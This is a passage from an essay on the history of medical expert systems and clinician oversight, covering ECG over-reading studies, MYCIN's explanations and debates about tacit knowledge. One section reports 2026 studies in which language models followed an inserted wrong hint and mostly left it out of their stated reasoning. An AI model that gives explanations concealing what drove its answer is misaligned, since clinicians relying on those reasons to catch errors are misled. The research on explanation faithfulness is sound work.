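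Letting each hospital adjust the program's settings was a sensible way to reduce editing, but it makes the number of edits even harder to interpret. Two hospitals with different settings could each sign nearly every draft unchanged while giving the same patient different diagnoses. The program's agreement with its users would partly reflect how carefully they had set it up.

Changing the program's settings could not resolve some questions. One of the patent's standard sentences covers patients who do worse on a test of sustained heavy breathing than their other results would predict, "suggesting poor effort or concurrent neuromuscular disease". Breathing tests are reliable only if the patient tries as hard as possible. A technician who watched the test might know whether the patient had done so, but the program had only the measurements, so it could only offer both explanations.

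### An instrument that printed its own interpretation

The other program from that first decade to reach routine use also interpreted a laboratory test. Serum protein electrophoresis uses an electric field to separate the proteins in a blood sample into bands, which a scanning densitometer turns into a curve. *Developing Microprocessor-Based Expert Models for Instrument Interpretation* (Weiss, Kulikowski and Galen, 1981) describes a program that took the heights of the peaks and the areas under parts of the curve directly from the densitometer. A technician typed in only a few items, such as the patient's age and some features that were easier to judge by eye.

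The team began with ten conclusions and one rule for each. Over six months of testing and revision with specialists, the system grew to 38 conclusions and 82 rules, many of which dealt with how the conclusions affected one another. Each conclusion was marked as confirmed, denied or unknown, with no finer degrees of certainty. The team wrote and tested the rules on a large computer, then translated them automatically into code for a microprocessor small enough to work with the densitometer. The result was the first medical device on the market developed using AI techniques.

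The specialists found every interpretation acceptable in 256 test cases covering all 38 conclusions. This result is weaker than it may appear, because they had helped refine the rules and because specialists can accept an interpretation they would not have chosen themselves. They expected other users to disagree about how much detail the conclusions should contain. They also left out infrequent problems, which they thought would detract from a product meant for wide distribution. In unusual cases, users could add their own written opinion.

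The system therefore needed a specialist partly because of a product decision. The designers could have included rules for rare conditions, but they preferred a simpler instrument and relied on the user to recognise when a sample fell outside its range. A laboratory without an expert on serum proteins might be unable to do this.

Weiss and colleagues thought physicians would accept such programs more readily than consultation systems because physicians would see the interpretation as an extension of the instrument. As evidence, they cited electrocardiograms, which computers were already interpreting commercially.

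### Measuring the heartbeat

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Each heartbeat produces a series of waves, and physicians look for signs of disease in their shape and timing. Work on reading ECGs by computer began before DENDRAL. According to *The birth of computerized electrocardiography* (2007), Hubert Pipberger became director of a research programme at the Veterans Administration hospital in Washington in 1957, and Cesar Caceres led a second effort at the National Institutes of Health from 1959.

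Pipberger's first program only took measurements. Jenkins explains in *Automated Electrocardiography and Arrhythmia Monitoring* that it found where each wave began and ended and calculated the intervals between them. Pipberger and others later added decision trees that used the measurements to reach a diagnosis. A typical criterion resembles RULE011: a particular upward spike taller than 1.5 millivolts suggests that the wall of the heart's main pumping chamber has thickened. Caceres used the kind of criteria that cardiologists already applied by eye. Weiss and colleagues classed the ECG programs as traditional algorithms, but these programs left the physician with the same job as PUFF did.

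Pipberger's program eventually gave each diagnosis a probability, and the probabilities had to add up to 1. *Automated ECG Interpretation* (2021), a history co-written by Peter Macfarlane, who helped develop the University of Glasgow's program, points out that this could confuse readers. For example, a first recording might give a probability of 0.9 for an old heart attack. If a later recording also showed a thickened heart wall, the probability of the heart attack would have to fall to keep the total at 1, even though the patient's history had not changed.

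In an experiment at the National Institutes of Health in the early 1970s, Jim Bailey and his colleagues found a more serious weakness. They took ECGs recorded at 1,000 samples per second and separated the odd-numbered samples from the even-numbered ones. This gave them two almost identical versions of the same heartbeats, between which a physician would have seen no difference. When they ran both versions through two programs, one program gave similar interpretations of the pair only 49.8% of the time, and the other 79.7%. Programs that rely on fixed limits are prone to this, because a spike that measures 1.49 millivolts in one version and 1.51 in the other falls on different sides of a 1.5-millivolt limit.

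Hospitals therefore had good reason to have someone review and correct the computer's reading, a practice known as over-reading. The reviewer was not always a physician. The Mayo Clinic, which was reportedly recording more than 100,000 ECGs a year by the early 1970s, trained experienced technicians to review the reports of an early IBM program, and they eventually did so independently. In Sweden, *Evaluation of a Computer Programme for Interpretation of 12-lead Electrocardiograms* (Landelius and Nordgren, 1979) found that experienced readers essentially agreed with another program on 83.5% of 493 ECGs. Some of the clinically significant disagreements arose because the readers and the program used different criteria.

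### Nine programs and eight cardiologists

*The Diagnostic Performance of Computer-programs for the Interpretation of Electrocardiograms* (Willems, Abreulima and colleagues, 1991) tested nine programs and eight cardiologists on ECGs from 1,220 people whose condition doctors had established without relying on the ECG. Both groups could therefore be checked against an independent diagnosis, since comparing them only with each other would not show which was right. Of the 1,220 people, 382 were controls and the rest had had a heart attack, had a thickened heart wall, or both. The table gives the median percentage of cases that each group identified correctly.

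| | Programs | Cardiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Thickened left ventricle | 56.6% | 63.9% |
| Thickened right ventricle | 31.8% | 46.6% |
| Heart attack, front wall | 77.1% | 84.9% |
| Heart attack, lower wall | 58.8% | 71.7% |
| Total accuracy | 69.7% | 76.3% |

The cardiologists did better in every category, although the best programs nearly matched the most accurate of them. This supported over-reading, at least where a cardiologist was available. But over-reading could still miss many abnormalities, because the median cardiologist failed to identify more than a third of the thickened left ventricles and more than half of the thickened right ones.

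The choice of standard also changed how the programs compared. Those that applied conventional criteria agreed better with the cardiologists, while those that used statistics agreed better with the patients' actual conditions. Macfarlane's history gives the example of a patient with high blood pressure and an enlarged heart whose ECG looks normal. A conventional program and a cardiologist would both report a normal ECG and miss the thickened ventricle. A statistical program would be more likely to report it. A cardiologist reviewing that report might delete the correct diagnosis, and a count of edits would include the deletion as the program's mistake.

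The results are now mainly of historical interest. *Performance of seven ECG interpretation programs*, a later comparison, notes that the programs in such early studies are no longer available and some used an electrode arrangement that has since fallen out of use.

### Over-reading in 2025 and 2026

Professional guidance in the United States still treats the computer's reading as an aid and requires a physician to over-read every report. *Computer-Interpreted Electrocardiograms*, a 2017 review in the *Journal of the American College of Cardiology*, also calls confirmation by an experienced reader essential.

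Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues (2025), in *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, examined what physicians at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles did with 159,630 program-drafted ECG reports between 2011 and 2023. The hospital used a widely sold rule-based program from GE. Physicians changed 31.3% of the reports. They deleted "anterior infarct", a heart attack in the front wall, from 44.6% of the reports that contained it, and "inferior infarct", one in the lower wall, from 32.0%. They also added many findings. For example, the program identified an electronic pacemaker in the ventricle in 446 reports, but 2,036 reports listed one after review.

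The proportion of reports that physicians edited fell from 42.2% in 2011–12 to 18.4% in 2023, after peaking at 47.6% in 2015–16. The 2023 figure suggests that physicians now accept about the same share of ECG reports unchanged as Pacific Medical Center's specialists did with PUFF. The newer software versions that the hospital installed over this period probably explain part of the fall. But the physicians and the hospital's practices changed too, and Chiu and colleagues could not separate these effects.

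Physicians differed widely in how often they changed reports. Chiu and colleagues excluded those who changed more than 95% of their reports, because including them would have distorted the results. Among the rest, physicians with less than 15 years' experience changed 24.7% of reports, those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%, and those with more than 36 years changed 28.4%. Any difference in the text counted as a change, so rewording a sentence counted the same as correcting a missed heart attack. Physicians also disagree about what an ECG shows. In *Deep learning-based analysis of 12-lead electrocardiograms in school-age children*, three physicians initially gave the same interpretation for only 71% of the ECGs.

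Omissions are especially easy for a physician to miss when reviewing a draft. The physician can catch a false statement by checking it against the trace, but catching an omission requires reading the whole trace as if there were no draft. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* compares automatic readings with detailed analysis for 526 patients and finds about 39% of the readings incorrect. Of these, 58% missed an abnormality and 57% reported one that was not there, so some did both.

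Some newer AI tools have the same weakness. A February 2026 study, *Evaluation of artificial intelligence-based electrocardiogram analysis tools in patients with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy*, covers 681 patients with a disease that thickens the heart muscle. One tool reported no abnormality in 82.2% of them, although manual reading found inverted T waves, a common warning sign, in 74%. The tool identified atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in 4.3%, while manual reading found it in 24.8%. When the tool did report atrial fibrillation, it was right 96.6% of the time, so a physician who checked only what it had written would have found very little to correct.

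Chiu and colleagues nevertheless cite work in which reports from deep-learning systems, which learn from large numbers of examples, needed fewer major edits than those from standard commercial software. These examples are often ECGs that cardiologists have already over-read. Macfarlane and his co-author argue that a system trained this way is designed to match cardiologists and cannot inherently surpass them, although they acknowledge that others disagree. Such a system would at least be more consistent, since a cardiologist may interpret the same ECG differently a few weeks later.

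Developers are also automating work that technicians do before a physician sees the report. Patients may wear a portable ECG recorder for days, and technicians normally label the heartbeats. *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography* (2025) describes a test of an algorithm that would take over this work, using 14,606 recordings averaging 14 days. Another system, ECG-GPT, writes a diagnostic statement from an image of an ECG. *Artificial intelligence-based automated interpretation of images of electrocardiograms* (2026) presents it partly as a response to the shortage of experts in poorer settings, where there may be no one qualified to check its output.

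An American Heart Association statement reported by Cardiovascular Business recommends that AI support clinical judgment rather than replace it. For ordinary ECG findings, a physician can do this by looking at the trace. But AI systems can also detect conditions that no one can see in the trace, such as a tendency to atrial fibrillation in a patient whose rhythm is normal at the time. In one study described in Macfarlane's history, a system correctly classified 79% of the patients who had this condition and 79.5% of those who did not.

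A system with similar accuracy can still be wrong about most of the people it flags for a fairly rare condition, as an example in the history shows. Suppose 500 people in a group of 10,000 have the condition, and the system correctly classifies 80% of them and 80% of the others. It will correctly flag 400 people and wrongly flag 1,900, so only 17.4% of those it flags will have the condition. A cardiologist could not pick out the 400 by reviewing the ECGs and would have to order another test.

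## Explanations that let the user check the reasoning

A cardiologist can check an ECG report against the trace, but a physician who consulted MYCIN had no similar way to check its advice, because the advice came from rules stored inside the program. MYCIN's builders therefore gave physicians a way to see which rules it was using. They explain in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* that physicians have a "moral and legal responsibility" for the consequences of their actions, and must therefore understand a recommendation well enough to accept responsibility for acting on it. A similar idea later became part of a US legal test for medical software.

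MYCIN's builders say they came to this view gradually. To help him find faults in the program, Shortliffe first added a command called RULE, which displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. At the group's weekly meetings, someone pointed out that an English version would partly justify the program's questions to a physician, so the group wrote a translator. In 1973 Gorry, who had worked at MIT on a program for diagnosing acute kidney failure, published an essay that greatly influenced the group. He argued that experts could use and improve such a program directly only if it showed the facts and steps behind its conclusions, so that they could correct any that were wrong. Explanation became a major part of the work on MYCIN for the next two years.

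### WHY and HOW

Randall Davis replaced RULE with two commands, WHY and HOW. Both used the history tree, a record the program built during the consultation. For each goal, the tree stored whether the program had asked the user or tried rules, which rules had succeeded, and which condition had made each of the others fail. WHY moved up the tree from a question to the goal it served, while HOW moved down from a conclusion to the evidence for it.

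The following exchange is invented, but it imitates a real one in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues. The program has printed a question about whether an organism is anaerobic, and the physician types WHY. The program prints:

> This will help to determine the identity of the organism. The program has already established that (1.1) the organism is gram-negative and (1.2) it is rod-shaped. Therefore, if (1.3) it is anaerobic, there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is bacteroides. RULE036.

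The physician types WHY again, and the program prints that the organism's identity is needed to determine what the treatment must cover. The physician then types HOW 1.1 to find out where the first condition came from. The program prints that the physician supplied it in answer to question 11. If the program had inferred it from other facts, it would have listed the rules it used and their certainty factors.

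The physician could also type questions in English after the consultation. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* reproduces a case in which this could have been valuable. The physician had answered no to the program's question about whether a patient with meningitis was a compromised host. From that answer, one rule concluded with complete certainty that the patient's immune system was not suppressed. A second rule then concluded, also with complete certainty, that the patient had not received corticosteroids, which suppress the immune system. The program therefore did not apply its rule linking steroids to *E. coli* and two other bacteria.

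Suppose the patient had been taking steroids, but the physician forgot this when answering a broad question. The prescription might still have looked sensible. A physician who asked how the program had inferred that the patient was not on steroids would have found the mistake and the answer that caused it. But the program did not print every inference unprompted, so the physician had to suspect something first.

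### What physicians said they wanted

Randy Teach, an educational psychologist, and Shortliffe surveyed physicians about what would make a consultation program acceptable. *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, published in 1981, covers two groups. The first had registered for a course on medical computing at Stanford, and 85 of them (90%) completed the questionnaire. The second was a random sample of 149 Stanford faculty members and affiliated physicians, of whom 61 (41%) replied. The 146 respondents rated 15 possible requirements on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The table gives some of the averages.

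| Requirement | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| Be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| Display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| Display common sense | 0.75 |
| Never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| Become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

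When Teach and Shortliffe surveyed physicians about computer consultation programs, the physicians ranked the ability to explain advice first among 15 capabilities. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a program that gave its advice dogmatically, however accurate it was.

The ratings do not quite support this. Both accuracy items described a program that never made a mistake, which no human consultant could match, and no item described a program as accurate as a specialist. A physician could think perfection unnecessary and still prefer an accurate program without explanations to a less accurate one with them. No item compared those two options. The physicians also disagreed more about whether a program should never misdiagnose (a standard deviation of 1.31) than about whether it should explain itself (0.80).

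More than half of the sample had signed up for a course on the subject, and everyone came from around Stanford. Teach and Shortliffe saw no reason to expect very different results nationwide, although they conceded in a footnote that they could not generalise with certainty. Half of the course participants completed the questionnaire again afterwards. Their average rating across all requirements rose from 0.44 to 0.72, while the order of importance stayed the same. The lecturers were developing consultation programs, so they may have influenced what the participants thought such programs should do.

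The survey is good evidence that these physicians wanted explanations, but it could not show whether the explanations would help them find errors. That depended on what the explanations contained.

### The tetracycline rule

Clancey was building GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, and had expected MYCIN's explanations to provide much of the teaching material. He was surprised by how little they could do for a student. His 1983 analysis uses this rule as an example:

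> If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline.

The medical reason is that the drug is deposited in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. MYCIN contained the patient's age and the prohibition, but none of the steps between them. It could print the rule to show why it had ruled out the drug, but had no information about why the rule was sound. The rule had puzzled Clancey since soon after he joined the project. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls writing an essay in April 1975 about why the rule was so hard to understand. He knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct.

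Knowing the reason for a rule matters most when a physician should break it. If a child has a potentially fatal infection and needs tetracycline, treating the infection matters more than avoiding discoloured teeth. A specialist who knows that the rule is there to protect the teeth can make that judgement, but a novice who sees only the prohibition cannot tell whether the drug might kill the child.

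A rule trace could also mislead someone who did not know the field. One of MYCIN's rules lists two bacteria as possible causes of meningitis if, among other conditions, the patient is over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition is there only because children are unlikely to be alcoholics, so the program can skip the question about alcoholism for them. A physician would realise this, but a student could easily conclude that being over 17 was itself evidence for those bacteria. The order of the questions could also mislead, because MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in the order they were entered, whereas a physician often has a reason for asking about one thing before another.

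The gap was most serious for rules based on a causal process and rules whose purpose was unstated. It mattered less for RULE036, which identifies bacteroides by its properties and leaves little more to explain. Wallis and Shortliffe give another example of the problem, a MYCIN rule for combining carbenicillin with an aminoglycoside, a different type of antibiotic. The rule omitted the fact that the two drugs reinforce each other against serious *Pseudomonas* infections. An infectious-disease specialist would have known this, but MYCIN's intended users might not have.

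Adding the reasons was difficult because a causal explanation has no natural stopping point. For example, an account of how tetracycline binds in bone soon leads to the theory of chemical bonds. The useful amount of detail depends on what the reader already knows, and Wallis built an experimental program that adjusted its explanations to that knowledge. Clancey wrote another program that related MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis to the usual course of an infection, from the organism's entry into the body to the first symptoms. For the rule about alcoholism, it printed that alcoholics can inhale secretions carrying organisms from the mouth and throat into the lungs.

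Physicians often could not give the reasons either, or gave them slowly and tentatively, when Clancey and his colleagues asked them to justify rules they believed and followed. Sometimes the reason physicians had learned was wrong. Medical students had long remembered that low glucose in the spinal fluid indicates bacterial meningitis by thinking of the bacteria as eating the glucose. Biological research had discredited this explanation, but the rule still worked. By 1993, Clancey no longer thought of a justification as objective proof that a rule was correct, since people can find any number of arguments for or against a rule.

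### Reasons written by language models

Language models can easily supply the background that MYCIN lacked, including tetracycline's effect on teeth. But they generate their reasons as text, and nothing guarantees that those reasons match what determined the answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it does match. MYCIN's trace was faithful in this sense. It was an English translation of the rules the program had applied, so if RULE036 appeared as support for a conclusion, it had contributed to that conclusion.

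*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. Each model had to list up to five reasons for its answer and quote the part of the question that each reason relied on. The researchers then blacked out the quoted passages one at a time and ran the model again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

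On its own, this is weak evidence that the reasons were unfaithful. An exam question often contains several clues to the same diagnosis, so removing one may make no difference even if the model used them all. MYCIN would often have failed the same test, because its rules overlapped. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one passage at a time can underestimate its influence. They also found that removing a passage corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right answers wrong. But each model had only 8 to 14 wrong answers to correct, and overall accuracy fell slightly when passages were missing.

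In a second, more convincing test, the researchers added a sentence to the question stating that a wrong option was correct. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations but still followed it 80% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned it. A physician reading an explanation that left out the hint would have found medical arguments for the answer and no sign of the sentence that had prompted it.

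The hint was unusually blunt. When the researchers instead put the correct answer in the same position in every example they gave the models, this had almost no effect. A referral letter that names the wrong diagnosis might influence a model much as the hint did, but the researchers did not test this.

Other research suggests that faithfulness varies with the model and the task, as *Lie to Me* (2026) also notes. Models trained to reason at length are more faithful than others but still far from reliable. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites work in which such models mentioned hints in less than 20% of the cases where they had relied on them. Written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer, according to research reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), but a model can also keep writing long after it has settled on an answer.

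This may help explain an odd result in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), which tested several models on 150 medical exam questions. Correct answers often had less faithful explanations than incorrect ones, perhaps because the models could answer the easier questions without the steps they wrote down. A correct answer does not guarantee a faithful explanation, so *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) recommends measuring the two separately.

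A clinician can still use an unfaithful explanation. If a model cites a shadow on a scan, a radiologist can look for the shadow and decide whether it supports the diagnosis, regardless of what led the model to that diagnosis. This requires the same medical knowledge that users needed to follow MYCIN's explanations. In another part of their study, Afolabi and colleagues had five physicians and ten laypeople rate the models' answers to 30 patients' questions. The physicians distinguished clearly between the models, while the laypeople rated them all about equally well.

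### Do explanations help clinicians catch errors?

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from brief descriptions and scans. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The last group was the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI and 7.2 points higher than the group given only a diagnosis.

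Spitzer and colleagues attribute the improvement to radiologists being better able to judge when the model was wrong, but their figures give little support for this when step-by-step reasoning is compared with a single diagnosis and brief text. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning adopted the model's wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time. Those who saw a single diagnosis did so 25.0% or 30.6% of the time, depending on whether the brief text was accurate. Those who saw the list of five did so much more often, 63.3% to 80.0% of the time.

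Part of the gain probably came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it did not. The reasoning had no significant effect in cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format. However, a separate analysis that adjusted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct still favoured step-by-step reasoning, so the explanations may have helped in some other way, such as by persuading radiologists to accept correct diagnoses they would otherwise have rejected. The step-by-step group saw only four wrong diagnoses in 20 cases, so the experiment was not well suited to measuring how often explanations expose errors.

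Few studies have measured this directly. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, covers 51 studies, but only six tested safety experimentally, for instance by including cases that the AI had misclassified. Two found that explanations made clinicians safer, and two found that they did harm. In one of these last two, clinicians followed the AI in 86% of the cases it had deliberately been made to get wrong. In the other, more detailed explanations reduced diagnostic accuracy. A fifth study found no effect, and the sixth found that explanations made clinicians more confident whether the AI was right or wrong.

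The two successful studies both used explanations designed to prevent easy agreement. One made the AI's advice harder to accept quickly, and the other presented contrasting explanations. Members of the Stanford group had tried a related approach in the early 1980s. Greg Cooper's program NESTOR criticised a physician's diagnostic hypotheses about calcium disorders, and Curt Langlotz adapted ONCOCIN, an adviser on cancer treatment, to criticise a physician's treatment plan. Because the physician had already proposed a plan, ONCOCIN could focus its explanation on where its own plan differed.

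## Knowledge the rules left out

Physicians could use a MYCIN rule well without being able to justify it, because they knew what its terms meant in practice. In 1985 the sociologist of science Harry Collins and his colleagues Green and Draper argued that expert systems depended heavily on this kind of knowledge. Their British Computer Society conference paper, *Where's the Expertise?*, held that a system seems expert partly because a competent user reads its questions correctly, supplies the context it lacks and repairs its mistakes. The paper shared the conference's award for technical merit, according to Collins and Thorne's *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026), so at least some people in the field took it seriously.

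The user supplies largely tacit knowledge, which people use in practice but cannot fully state as rules. According to one argument, someone must always supply it because an expert system contains only what experts managed to say about their work. No rule can spell out every condition for applying it. Someone still has to decide whether the patient in the bed fits the words, and a further rule for deciding that would also need interpreting. People learn to make these decisions by working alongside others who already make them. The program has never done so, so the person running it has to decide.

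### One rule and two physicians

A rule in an early version of MYCIN lost its reference to a person's judgement when it was entered. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter of the Stanford group's book, reproduces a 1974 session in which someone typed in RULE200. The rule concluded with a certainty of 0.9 that an organism was bacteroides if it was a gram-negative rod, was anaerobic, came from the blood, and "you think the portal was the GI tract", meaning that the organism had entered the body through the gut. The program then printed its own version for approval, which omitted "you think" and stated that the portal of entry "is GI". The user typed YES to approve it.

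Suppose two physicians consult the program about the same man, who had bowel surgery a week ago and now has an anaerobic gram-negative rod in his blood. Both have the same facts and use the program properly. A specialist notes the surgery, sees no other likely source and answers that the organism came from the gut, so the rule contributes 0.9. A newly qualified doctor takes the program's question about the source as a request for proof, such as a leak on a scan, and answers "unknown", so the program skips the rule. If the newly qualified doctor had named the gut with a certainty of 4 out of 10, the rule would have contributed 0.36.

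The builders could have fixed this by adding a rule that treats recent bowel surgery as evidence that the organism came from the gut. Users would then have had to decide what counts as recent, and whether removing a polyp through an endoscope is surgery. So the argument is correct that some judgement always remains. But most doctors would agree on what counts as surgery far more readily than on a portal of entry, and each fix of this kind leaves the user with an easier decision. The argument does not show that the remaining judgement must be difficult or require a specialist.

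In his 1990 book *Artificial Experts*, quoted by Ennals in *Book Reviews*, Collins concluded that the impossibility of fully explaining knowledge causes insoluble problems only if people expect non-experts to use the system. This caused little difficulty for DENDRAL or PUFF. It mattered more for MYCIN, although its intended users, physicians, shared most of the background its questions assumed.

### Skills that experts could not put into words

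Some of the evidence for tacit knowledge comes from physics. Russian scientists had measured the quality factor of sapphire, which describes how slowly a vibration in the crystal dies away. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, reports that nobody in the West successfully repeated the measurements until the summer of 1999, some 20 years later. He attributes at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge of the method not being passed on. Collins had also worked with colleagues at the University of Bath on an expert system for teaching people to grow specialised semiconductor crystals. Ennals uses this work to distinguish extracting the rules of a craft from learning to practise it.

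The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart made a stronger claim in *Mind over Machine* (1986). They argued that beginners follow rules, but with enough experience people mostly recognise a situation and see what to do. In one demonstration, the chess master Julio Kaplan played at five seconds a move while adding up numbers read to him at about one per second. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master, though he can hardly have been consciously working through rules while adding.

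If Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus were right, experts trying to help a knowledge engineer tend to fall back on the rules that beginners learn, and a program built from those rules should perform like a competent beginner. MYCIN did better than that in the meningitis study, so the experts must have stated much of what mattered for choosing the drugs.

This is probably because the task was narrow. The AI researchers Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik thought expectations of expert systems had become unrealistic, and wrote in *Expert Systems* (1986) that a system's success was often due to its narrow focus. Choosing drugs from a written summary is a small part of looking after someone with meningitis, and perhaps the part that experts can most easily put into words.

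Collins also disagreed with the Dreyfus brothers about where expertise lies. In *Three Dimensions of Expertise* (2011), he writes that psychologists and philosophers tend to treat it as a property of special individuals. He thinks it belongs to groups, whose members learn from one another what to notice and what to ignore. On this view, interviewing one expert for longer would not have been enough to supply the knowledge the rules lacked.

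### What the engineers counted as knowledge

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe did extended fieldwork among people who built expert systems. *The Construction of Work in Artificial Intelligence* (1993) reports that when they described their own jobs, they tended to count thinking and programming as work and leave out the meetings, messages and other dealings with people that took up much of the day. Forsythe argued that they studied their experts in the same selective way. An interview about how a specialist solves problems would miss anything that neither person thought of as problem-solving.

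Forsythe connected this habit with a failure the builders called falling off the "knowledge cliff", in which programs performed well on the cases they covered and then failed abruptly just outside them. The builders considered this a purely technical problem, but Forsythe thought it also came from their assumptions about what knowledge was. Roy replies in *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation* that the fault lay largely in the restrictive forms in which engineers had to write knowledge down, rather than in how they thought about it.

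Both explanations fit parts of the record. Myers knew that the order of a patient's symptoms was important, but INTERNIST-1 could not express it, so there the form was to blame. Forsythe's explanation works better for routines that experts hardly notice. For example, a lung specialist looks up a patient's earlier visits, which PUFF could not use. Someone watching the specialist at work would easily see this, but the specialist could easily forget to mention it in an interview about how to read a test. However, MYCIN's builders were not as narrow as Forsythe's account might suggest. They describe spending considerable time with their experts, trying to understand the experts' larger view of infectious disease.

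Marc Berg, who studied decision tools in Dutch and British medicine during the 1990s, pointed out that hospitals made changes to suit the program. Before a program for diagnosing abdominal pain could work, for instance, doctors had to collect the same findings from every patient and agree on what each term meant. This gives the builders another way to deal with the two physicians and RULE200. If the hospital trains everyone to answer the question about the gut the same way, the specialist's private understanding of it matters less, but clinicians must organise part of their work around the program's form.

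*Embedding expert systems in semi-formal domains* (Whitley, 1990) describes PESYS, a program meant to help users deal with the gaps themselves. It could display extra information about what a question meant and linked documents about the terms in its rules, to let users find the limits of the knowledge base and apply their own skill beyond them. One application helped people file tax returns. The approach was a sensible response to Collins's argument, but it still relied on users noticing that they needed help.

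### The builders' reply

MYCIN's builders agreed that getting knowledge out of experts was hard. Feigenbaum, Buchanan and their colleagues had run into the problem in DENDRAL by 1970 and described it as a bottleneck. At first they wrote chemical facts directly into the program's code. One function returned an element's atomic weight, such as 12 for carbon, and someone had to rewrite it whenever a new element or isotope came up. Storing such facts separately made them easy to add but did not make it easier to find out what an expert knew.

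*Knowledge Engineering* identifies the hardest stage as the first, when the engineer helps the expert to name the important concepts and arrange them. The engineer knows much less about the field, and the words an expert uses with a novice are probably too crude for solving difficult problems. The builders therefore never expected to collect the knowledge in one piece. They went round a loop:

1. The expert said which rules to add or change.
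2. The engineer changed the knowledge base.
3. The engineer reran old cases to see whether the changes had upset any of them.
4. If they had, the engineer discussed the problem with the expert and went back to the beginning.
5. Otherwise the expert tried new cases until something went wrong.
6. They stopped when a substantial number of cases had produced no problems.

An expert who cannot list everything relevant to an infection may still see at once that a particular prescription is wrong, and say why. Randall Davis wrote TEIRESIAS to draw on this ability. The program helped experts correct MYCIN's rules during a consultation. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (1979) explains that the expert had to find out what MYCIN's rules already covered before adding what was missing. The collaborating specialists never routinely used all of TEIRESIAS, but the builders thought it had shown that a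 specific case focuses an expert's attention.

The builders also had to give up two early assumptions. Some experts needed to see similar rules before they could decide how much certainty to attach to a new one, although the builders had expected them to write each rule without looking at the others. An expert also sometimes had to understand what a new rule would do to the final answer, whereas the builders had thought that experts could ignore how the program combined its rules. Adding knowledge was slower than the builders had hoped, but neither discovery suggested that it was impossible.

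One of Collins's own examples supports them. When the TEA laser was new, many scientists who built one from the circuit diagram could not get it to work. They stood a heavy capacitor on the bench, the natural place for it. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied its practice of mounting the capacitor upside down above the laser, which kept the wire connecting the two short. This made the difference because a short wire has low inductance, meaning that it does little to resist sudden changes in current. People could follow the practice without knowing why it worked. Scientists later understood the reason and wrote it down.

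Collins and Thorne accept that this type of tacit knowledge can become explicit, but they object that a field produces new tacit knowledge for as long as it advances, so the written rules are never complete. This objection is strong at the frontier of physics but weaker for routine diagnosis, where knowledge changes slowly enough that a team with enough money could probably have kept up.

A less obvious weakness of the builders' method was that the contributing experts ran the test cases. The loop could expose a gap only if the gap produced an answer that looked wrong. An expert trying a new case would read each question as he had meant it and enter the right answer, so RULE200 would work every time. The problem of a newly qualified doctor reading it differently would appear only once other people began using the program. This was a fixable fault in the testing, since the builders could have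 found many such gaps by having ordinary physicians enter the cases.

### Findings and the people who report them

In 1990, Randolph Miller defended the "standard view", that diagnostic programs may be useful aids but cannot replace people, against a critic named Mazoué. Mazoué had pointed out that human diagnosis is prone to error, and had claimed that collecting the data and making the diagnosis are independent tasks. If so, people could gather the findings and leave the diagnosis to the machine. Miller replied that diagnosis is more than finding a label for a set of descriptions. He argued that diagnosing efficiently and ethically requires broad knowledge of people as well as of diseases, and following how the patient's story develops over time. His argument did not depend on whether experts could state their rules.

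The disagreement is largely about whether the two tasks are independent. An invented consultation in *The Fundamental Fallacy of “Empathic AI”* shows why Miller might doubt that they are. A 63-year-old woman has had chest pains and two fainting spells, and her cardiologist suspects a narrowed heart valve. She tells him that she is fine. It later emerges that her son has just had a baby, that the family needs her and that she has a flight booked for the next day, so her answer looks more like a wish than a report of her symptoms. Someone who had recorded that she had no symptoms would have given INTERNIST-1 false information. The cardiologist needed some idea of the diagnosis to know that her answer was worth questioning.

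The same concern comes up in interviews with patients and health professionals in Sweden about an AI system for deciding how urgently people need care. *Influences on trust in the use of AI-based triage* quotes one participant who compared it to someone looking up the causes of nausea and missing "this little word 'pregnant'". This is weak evidence that a machine cannot take account of context, because pregnancy is easy to ask about and MYCIN already checked for it before recommending a drug. The woman's flight is better evidence, because nobody would think to put it on a list of questions for patients with chest pain.

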